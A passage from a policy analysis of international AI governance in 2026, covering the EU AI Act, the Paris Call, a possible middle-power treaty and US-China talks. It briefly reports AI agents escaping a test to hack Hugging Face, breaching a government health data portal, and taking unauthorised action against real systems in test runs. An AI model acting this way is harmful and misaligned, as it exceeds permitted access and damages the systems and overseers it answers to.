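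The declaration does not, however, oblige its signatories to keep supplying one another. It has no penalties, and its only practical step is to set up working groups. South Korea could sign it and restrict memory chip exports the next year without breaking a legal duty. Its dependence on the United States would hold it back, but that dependence existed before the declaration.

The American government also wants members of Pax Silica to avoid rival groups. The State Department said that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica" while taking a substantial part in initiatives that promote a competing vision, the Associated Press reports. A draft letter to 35 governments, described by Brookings, rules out "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target is China's World AI Cooperation Organization, but the wording could also apply to a middle-power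 treaty. It is not known whether the department sent the letter.

Pax Silica's members have had some freedom in practice. Kazakhstan also joined the Chinese organisation, and Finland, Norway and the Netherlands signed the September call for control of frontier AI. But that call is not binding and did not threaten the supply of chips to American companies, so it is weak evidence of how Washington would react to an embargo.

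China objects to the arrangement too. After the signing, its foreign ministry said it opposed closed and exclusive groups in AI, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

### Rules for the European market

Market regulation is a less hostile way to reach foreign developers than an embargo. A government can set conditions for everyone who sells in its territory without the agreement of foreign companies' home governments. The companies can accept those conditions or leave the market.

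Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has set duties for developers that put new general-purpose models on the European market. Developers whose models pose systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

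The clearest result came in July 2025, a year before those powers began, when the Commission published a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developer. So four of the five leading American developers accepted at least the safety chapter in writing, without any American treaty obligation.

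The Commission has had powers over AI models for only a few months, which is too short a time to show whether it will use them against a company that resists. Its cases can take years: it opened one against the social network X in December 2023 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, and announced a fine two years later.

Whether a developer complies with a market rule depends more on what the rule demands than on the size of the fine. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, a fifth of it in Europe. It would gladly spend $100 million on tests to protect that $10 billion. But if Europe told it to stop training more capable models, obeying would put the other $40 billion at risk from competitors, and the developer would do better to leave Europe. States can therefore use market rules to obtain testing and reporting much more easily than a halt to training.

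Some companies have already withheld products. Meta's licences for several of its Llama models barred companies and individuals based in the European Union from using the versions that process images, which remained available elsewhere.

The AI Act also has a gap that matters for loss of control. Its duties apply to models that a developer places on the European market, so a company could avoid them by training a model in the United States and using it only for its own research there. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July escaped from a test, which suggests that serious harm can begin before a company sells anything. The code of practice calls for developers to assess risks before release, but only for models they intend to sell in Europe.

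Regulation also risks retaliation. In December 2025, shortly after the fine on X, the United States barred the former European commissioner Thierry Breton from entering the country for his part in regulating American platforms. Brookings accepts that access to the European market has changed how American technology companies behave, but warns that regulation without independent capability is only "dependence management".

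### The Paris Call

Companies can also make commitments directly. Frontier AI has very few developers, so a government seeking a commitment from all of them would need only about a dozen signatures, while the landmine campaigners needed those of more than a hundred governments.

France tried this on 9 November 2026 with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the September call among the efforts it builds on. The initial signatories were six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) attributes these names to the Canadian prime minister's office.

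The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has a different list, which adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain and leaves out Sakana AI. The Dutch list of states probably shows who attended. It matches France plus the eight countries whose leaders took part according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, which names only six signatories. Elbalad News also reports that Japan's chief cabinet secretary said his country had decided not to sign because it did not want to favour a particular approach yet.

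The table sets out the main promises in the Dutch government's copy of the text.

| Promise | What weakens it |
|---|---|
| Developers disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | No standard for how much they must disclose |
| Developers support independent evaluation | Only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Developers build mechanisms to shut models down, including during training and internal use | No rule on when they must use them |
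| Signatories comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | Worth only as much as those standards |
| Signatories publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a common format | Nothing on who decides what is sensitive |
| Signatories share information about serious incidents | They agree only to explore whether a new mechanism would help |
| Governments offer whistleblowers confidential channels | No deadline |

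The promise about shutdown is the most interesting because it covers training and internal use, which European market rules barely reach. But the text is not binding, and a company that broke its word would face embarrassment at most. In *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, made a similar complaint in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. He did not object to the contents but said that such pledges had failed before because no regulator followed up on them.

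BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not sign the declaration. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion but did not sign. If the frontier consists of the five leading American developers and China's six leading AI companies, two of those eleven companies signed.

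Suppose each of those eleven developers has a 1% chance a year of causing a global catastrophe, and signing removes that developer's risk completely. The total yearly risk would be 10.5% with no signatures, 8.6% with two and 1% with ten. This overstates the benefit of voluntary promises, since the developers most willing to sign are probably the more careful ones.

Law seems to have been better than diplomacy at getting companies to sign. Google signed the European code of practice and xAI signed only its safety chapter, but neither signed the Paris Call. The AI Act applied to both companies whether or not they signed the code, and signing made it easier to show compliance. A company that ignores the Paris Call faces no comparable consequence.

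Governments could give some of the promises legal force through contracts. Canada is investing $1.6 billion in Cohere and could make outside testing a condition of the money, which a Canadian court could enforce. Brookings recommends that middle powers pool their public purchasing to support their own AI industries, and those contracts could also set safety terms for foreign suppliers. OpenAI or Anthropic might accept such terms to win a large government customer, unless the American government forbade it.

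## What a treaty drafted without the two could do

If the governments behind the September 2026 call turned it into a binding treaty, the parties would be the 20 countries whose leaders signed the call and the European Union, whose Commission president also signed. More could follow, since Finland's president is keeping the statement open to other leaders. The treaty's reach would depend on whether its duties fell on those who train AI models, those who sell them or those who use them.

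### A worked example

The parties would host at most 18% of the world's AI compute, which is the highest estimate for all countries outside the United States and China. Their actual share would be well below that, because Japan, South Korea, India, Britain, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia would not be members. If the parties hosted half of the compute outside the two states, which is only a guess, their share would be 5 to 9%.

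Counting the whole EU is generous, because a Commission president cannot commit the member states to a treaty by signing a statement. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that France, Italy and Poland did not sign.

The table shows what four possible duties would reach. The shares of GDP and population are rough calculations for 2025.

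| Duty | Who must obey | What it would reach | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | Developers and data centres in member countries | At most 18% of AI compute, and almost no frontier training | Developers train elsewhere |
| Testing before release | Anyone who sells a model in member countries | Markets with about 25% of world GDP | Models that companies keep for their own use |
| Incident reporting | Sellers, and organisations in member countries that suffer an incident | Incidents that harm members, and whatever sellers disclose | Accidents inside foreign laboratories |
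| Rules on deployment | Businesses and public bodies that use AI in member countries | About 9% of the world's people | Individuals who run downloaded models |

The training limit would achieve the least. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) places the frontier at 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in a Californian law, and judges that both Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada are below it. The treaty would therefore cover almost no frontier training.

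Even a limit on all AI computing would make little difference. If the parties had the full 18% of the world's AI compute and halved it, and none of that computing moved to countries outside the treaty, the world total would fall by 9%. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have, growth would replace the loss in less than six weeks.

A limit that also applied to foreign companies' data centres would cover a little more training. The United Arab Emirates, a signatory, could stop OpenAI from training frontier models at the campus in Abu Dhabi, though OpenAI could train them elsewhere. Singapore is the only signatory in Southeast Asia, so most of the training that Chinese companies do in rented data centres in the region would probably escape the limit. Adding Malaysia might extend the limit's reach more than adding several more European countries.

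A duty to test models before release would reach American and Chinese developers because it would apply to sellers. But the EU, with about 18% of world GDP, already requires developers to test the riskiest models, so the treaty would extend testing requirements only to the twelve signatories outside the EU, which have about 7% of world GDP. Few of them are likely to have such a rule already. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer and found no binding duty outside the EU for developers to have a model evaluated. Only 22% of all the provisions they found were in binding law.

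People disagree about whether requiring tests in some countries makes models safer in others. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that it doesn't, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller documentation for Europe. Others reply that the safety measures in the European code of practice apply to the model itself, and that maintaining a separate version for each market would cost too much. This reply is convincing when a test finds a dangerous flaw, because a developer that has fixed the flaw has little reason to sell the unfixed version elsewhere. It is less convincing for disclosure, which a company can easily limit to the countries that require it.

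Incident reporting doesn't always need the developer's cooperation. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia, another signatory, has said an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. A treaty could oblige Australia to tell the other parties about such a breach, regardless of what OpenAI disclosed.

Near misses would be the hard part. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people in 19 cases across ten test runs. Schwab and colleagues found that reporting rules in the countries they studied do not require developers to report near misses and do not add up related incidents that are each too small to count. A treaty could fix both faults with fairly little effort.

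Deployment rules would apply to all organised use of AI in the member countries, including use of Chinese open-weight models, but governments need a treaty less for these rules than for any others.

### What such a treaty could be for

An AI treaty could bind its members before they reach the frontier, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty bound countries that had no nuclear weapons. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would not restrict them today, but they would have to agree on it soon because they could quickly acquire enough chips to exceed it. If the campus planned for Mistral opens in 2028 with 1.3 million H100-equivalents, it could in principle run at 40% of its peak speed and complete 10²⁶ operations in just over two days.

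This purpose would matter more if the United States and China later agreed to stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that the next closest developer would probably catch up with them in a couple of years unless someone enforced the halt worldwide. Middle powers that had already accepted a limit would reduce that risk, though they might not keep to it. Finland and the Baltic states joined the mine ban when they saw no need for mines, and withdrew after deciding they needed them.

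For common conditions of market access, the best precedent is the Cartagena Protocol, which gave importing countries some control over what entered their territory. The Montreal Protocol went further and changed what outsiders did, but it could take effect only once countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals had joined. Measured by GDP, a crude proxy for the AI market, the September signatories have a quarter of the world total. The United States and China together have over 40%, so no coalition without them could reach two-thirds. Market conditions would therefore have to be undemanding enough for developers to accept under less pressure.

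Finland and Norway would also like the United States and China to join what they have begun. President Stubb told Politico, according to DCNews, that guardrails were in both powers' interest. He would prefer an agency within the UN, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea because the UN is involved. Prime Minister Støre hopes the G7 will take up the subject, as well as the G20 under Britain's coming presidency.

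China and France eventually joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it let them keep their nuclear weapons. An AI treaty would need to offer the United States and China something similar, and it would not do so if 20 smaller countries could outvote them. Another option is a separate protocol for the leading powers, as in the Treaty of Tlatelolco. In an AI version, the United States and China could promise only to report serious incidents.

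Having a treaty already drafted could matter a great deal after an accident. Schwab and colleagues summarise a Chatham House argument that effective global coordination will become feasible only after an AI crisis has crossed borders, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. If that is right, a treaty might do little for years and then suddenly become useful. It would still have to suit the crisis that happened, which its drafters cannot know in advance.

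Shared evaluation, like mine clearance, would benefit members even if nobody else joined. Small countries could rely on a common laboratory to test models before a hospital or power company used them. The laboratory could also publish results on non-members' models, much as the landmine campaign's yearly survey reports on countries that have not joined the treaty.

But it would need access to the models, and the American government can withdraw that access. The June 2026 order against Anthropic came less than two weeks after the company offered its most advanced model, Mythos, to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries (Winter-Levy, 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Carnegie Endowment). Washington later lifted the order. Evaluators could always test Chinese open-weight models, but these are usually some months behind.

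Of the purposes such a treaty could serve, creating political pressure inside the United States and China has the most doubtful precedent, since American restraint over landmines did not last. It depends on people in those countries who already want limits, and the United States has some. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control to superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared it and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

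A foreign treaty could give such politicians a text to cite, but it could also let their opponents present restraint as a foreign demand. China has no comparable public campaign that a treaty could strengthen.

### Why two might agree more easily than twenty

Concentration can also support the opposite conclusion, that a treaty on frontier AI should be easier to reach than one on landmines because so few governments have to agree. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups find it easier to cooperate. Everyone in a group enjoys a shared benefit whether or not they contributed to it, so each member is tempted to leave the contributing to others. In a large group, one member's refusal makes little difference and may go unnoticed. Members of a small group each receive a larger share of the benefit and quickly notice if another stops contributing.

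The political scientist Duncan Snidal applied similar reasoning to states in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985). He argued that a few states could sustain international cooperation without the one dominant state that many scholars thought it needed, provided that the few gained from cooperating even if no others contributed. Theorists call the smallest such number of states *k*. In Barrett's model of climate treaties, *k* was 3 in one example and 91 in the other.

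For safety in frontier AI, *k* might be 2. Suppose that careless development in the United States and in China each carries a 2% chance a year of a catastrophe that would cost each country $50 trillion. Either government can remove the danger from its own developers, at a cost of $1.5 trillion a year in lost business. Acting alone, it would avoid an expected loss of only $1 trillion a year. If both governments act, each avoids about $2 trillion a year and ends up half a trillion ahead, and every other country benefits without paying.

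A treaty between two parties is also easier to police. It has one relationship to monitor, while a treaty among 20 has 190. A party that detects a violation knows whom to suspect, and it can threaten to end its own restraint without punishing anyone innocent.

But each side has to consider that the other may cheat. If China secretly continued while the United States held back, the United States would pay $1.5 trillion and avoid only $1 trillion, leaving it $0.5 trillion worse off than with no agreement. On these numbers, the United States should still sign if it thinks the chance of cheating is below 50%.

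If falling behind a rival costs a further $3 trillion in lost markets and military strength, being cheated would cost $3.5 trillion. Signing would then make sense only if the chance of cheating were below one in eight. The benefit of an honest agreement is the same as before, but the agreement needs much better verification.

Snidal found in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that worries about a rival gaining more hinder cooperation most when there are only two states. With several states, one that gains less than a particular partner may still move ahead of the others. Having only two parties therefore simplifies the bargaining but makes their rivalry harder to overcome.

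The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on international control of atomic energy in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. They agreed on arms limits in 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up. The current American lead in compute makes AI look more like 1946 than 1972. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in a discussion reported by VOA that cooperation is harder because the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the relationship allows.

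### A draft for the United States and China to lead

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that thinks superintelligence could plausibly cause human extinction, has drafted the most detailed treaty of this kind. Its *International Agreement* would stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

The draft forbids any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models and about a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train its R1 model from January 2025. The institute set it low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods will make a run of any given size more capable over time.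 To slow that improvement, the draft also restricts research into better methods.

Verification would concentrate on chips.

1. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers.
2. The parties would track new chips from the few factories that make them.
3. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
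4. Inspectors would check what the chips were doing, at first by having continuing physical access and later, if the technology works, through tamper-resistant devices on the chips.

Sixteen H100s running at 40% of peak speed would take about five years to reach the upper limit, so small groups of chips would pose little danger on their own.

The institute argues that no AI agreement can work without the United States and China, and its draft makes them the first members of the governing council. States with particular leverage over AI development could join the council later, which would presumably help countries such as the Netherlands. The institute expects the United States and China to attract nearly all other countries, with sanctions against any that resisted.

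Such a treaty would still depend heavily on middle powers, because the rule on 16 chips would apply to universities and companies everywhere, not only in the two countries where frontier training takes place. Governments could begin by passing laws that require owners to report their chips, which would be useful whoever eventually led the treaty.

The institute admits that the political will does not yet exist, and that the agreement would mean giving up the American lead and might expose sensitive information. It estimates that an American pause without China would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. That gives the United States a reason to insist on Chinese participation, but China would have to believe that the Americans intended to give up their advantage.

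### What the two governments have agreed so far

The official talks cover much smaller steps. At their Washington summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry also announced a November round.

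An incident channel needs rules about when to use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. He suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

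Before travelling to China in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the dialogue's aims, including sharing good practice in testing advanced models and creating the direct channel for incidents.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting contains this agreement. In the Chinese state news agency's broader and vaguer version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump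 that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the military understanding would work or be monitored. The understanding is also a fairly small advance, since President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The incident channel does not seem to be working yet, and nothing the leaders announced would limit the training of frontier models. Bessent said the two countries would keep competing, and three days before the meeting his government had tightened its restrictions on chips for Chinese companies.

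The United States and China are on friendlier terms than this suggests. Their leaders have met three times in 2026, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A working channel for incidents would be an achievement, and both governments could learn from it how to exchange sensitive information. But anyone who opposes a middle-power treaty because the two leading states should act first has to accept that those states have barely started.

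### Who should act first

Supporters of a middle-power treaty argue that some country has to go first. At a meeting of AI policy specialists in Ottawa in June 2026, speakers proposed a coalition, perhaps led by Canada, that would have authority over AI companies independently of the United States and China. One said that staff at the leading American companies did not trust their own government to act in good faith, and so had privately asked middle powers to step forward. The remark is anonymous and second-hand, so it is weak evidence of what those staff think.

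An adviser who favoured a coalition described the main difficulty at the same meeting. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, the adviser said "nothing would happen" if the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development, and took this as a reason to build a coalition with more influence. That same week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one.

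Those who think the United States and China must come first have the stronger case on frontier training, where the two countries do nearly all of the regulated activity, but a much weaker one on testing, incident reports and deployment, which other governments can regulate now. Waiting also carries a risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute itself warns that verification will become harder as chips spread and supply chains become less concentrated.

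In *The Awareness Gap*, an essay from before the events of 2026, the Carnegie researcher Anton Leicht argues that middle powers have the wrong priority. He thinks they underestimate how fast AI is advancing and should be securing chips, data centres and access to models. Countries that fail to do so could lose jobs to AI without being able to tax the companies that profit. He recognises that middle powers could try to slow AI down by restricting ASML's exports or by regulating heavily enough to reduce developers' revenue, but he regards this as what desperate governments might do after missing their chance.

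His more recent writing, as Schwab and colleagues summarise it, opposes a treaty more directly. He argues that international agreements cannot bind an American government determined to control its own AI policy, and that European law has less influence abroad than it once did. He thinks middle powers should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders. The record of older treaties supports much of his argument, especially for frontier training. It is less clear that testing rules are futile, because most of the leading American developers signed at least part of the European code.

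The Carnegie study gives middle powers similar advice. Winter-Levy and two co-authors argue that the right strategy depends on how fast AI advances and on the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States will be able to withhold the best systems and will have good reason to. Some countries' best defence may then be to hold a place in the supply chain that the United States cannot do without. The study finds such positions valuable in almost every future it considers.

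The gap between free models and the best ones also affects what a treaty could do. If it stays small, rules on sellers will miss many users, and deployment rules will matter more. If it grows, a few sellers will supply nearly everything important, but member countries will be more afraid of losing access.

Leverage is also hard to use for two purposes at once. If the Netherlands promises the United States a reliable supply of ASML's machines in return for access to American models, it cannot easily threaten to withhold the machines to limit how Americans train those models. Columnist Gideon Rachman warns in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller countries are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Their dependence gives them a reason to want common rules but makes those rules harder to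 enforce.

The September signatories have already made different choices about access. Chatham House describes four approaches open to middle powers: specialising in part of the supply chain (for example, the Netherlands), aligning with the United States or China (the United Arab Emirates, with the United States), sharing resources (the EU) and hedging between suppliers (Singapore). All four of these examples backed the September call.

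Countries other than the United States and China could probably agree on incident reports and common tests, which would not require any of them to change what it is doing. A limit on training would divide them, because the United Arab Emirates has the most to lose from upsetting its American partners. Its campus would also add a good deal to the treaty's coverage.
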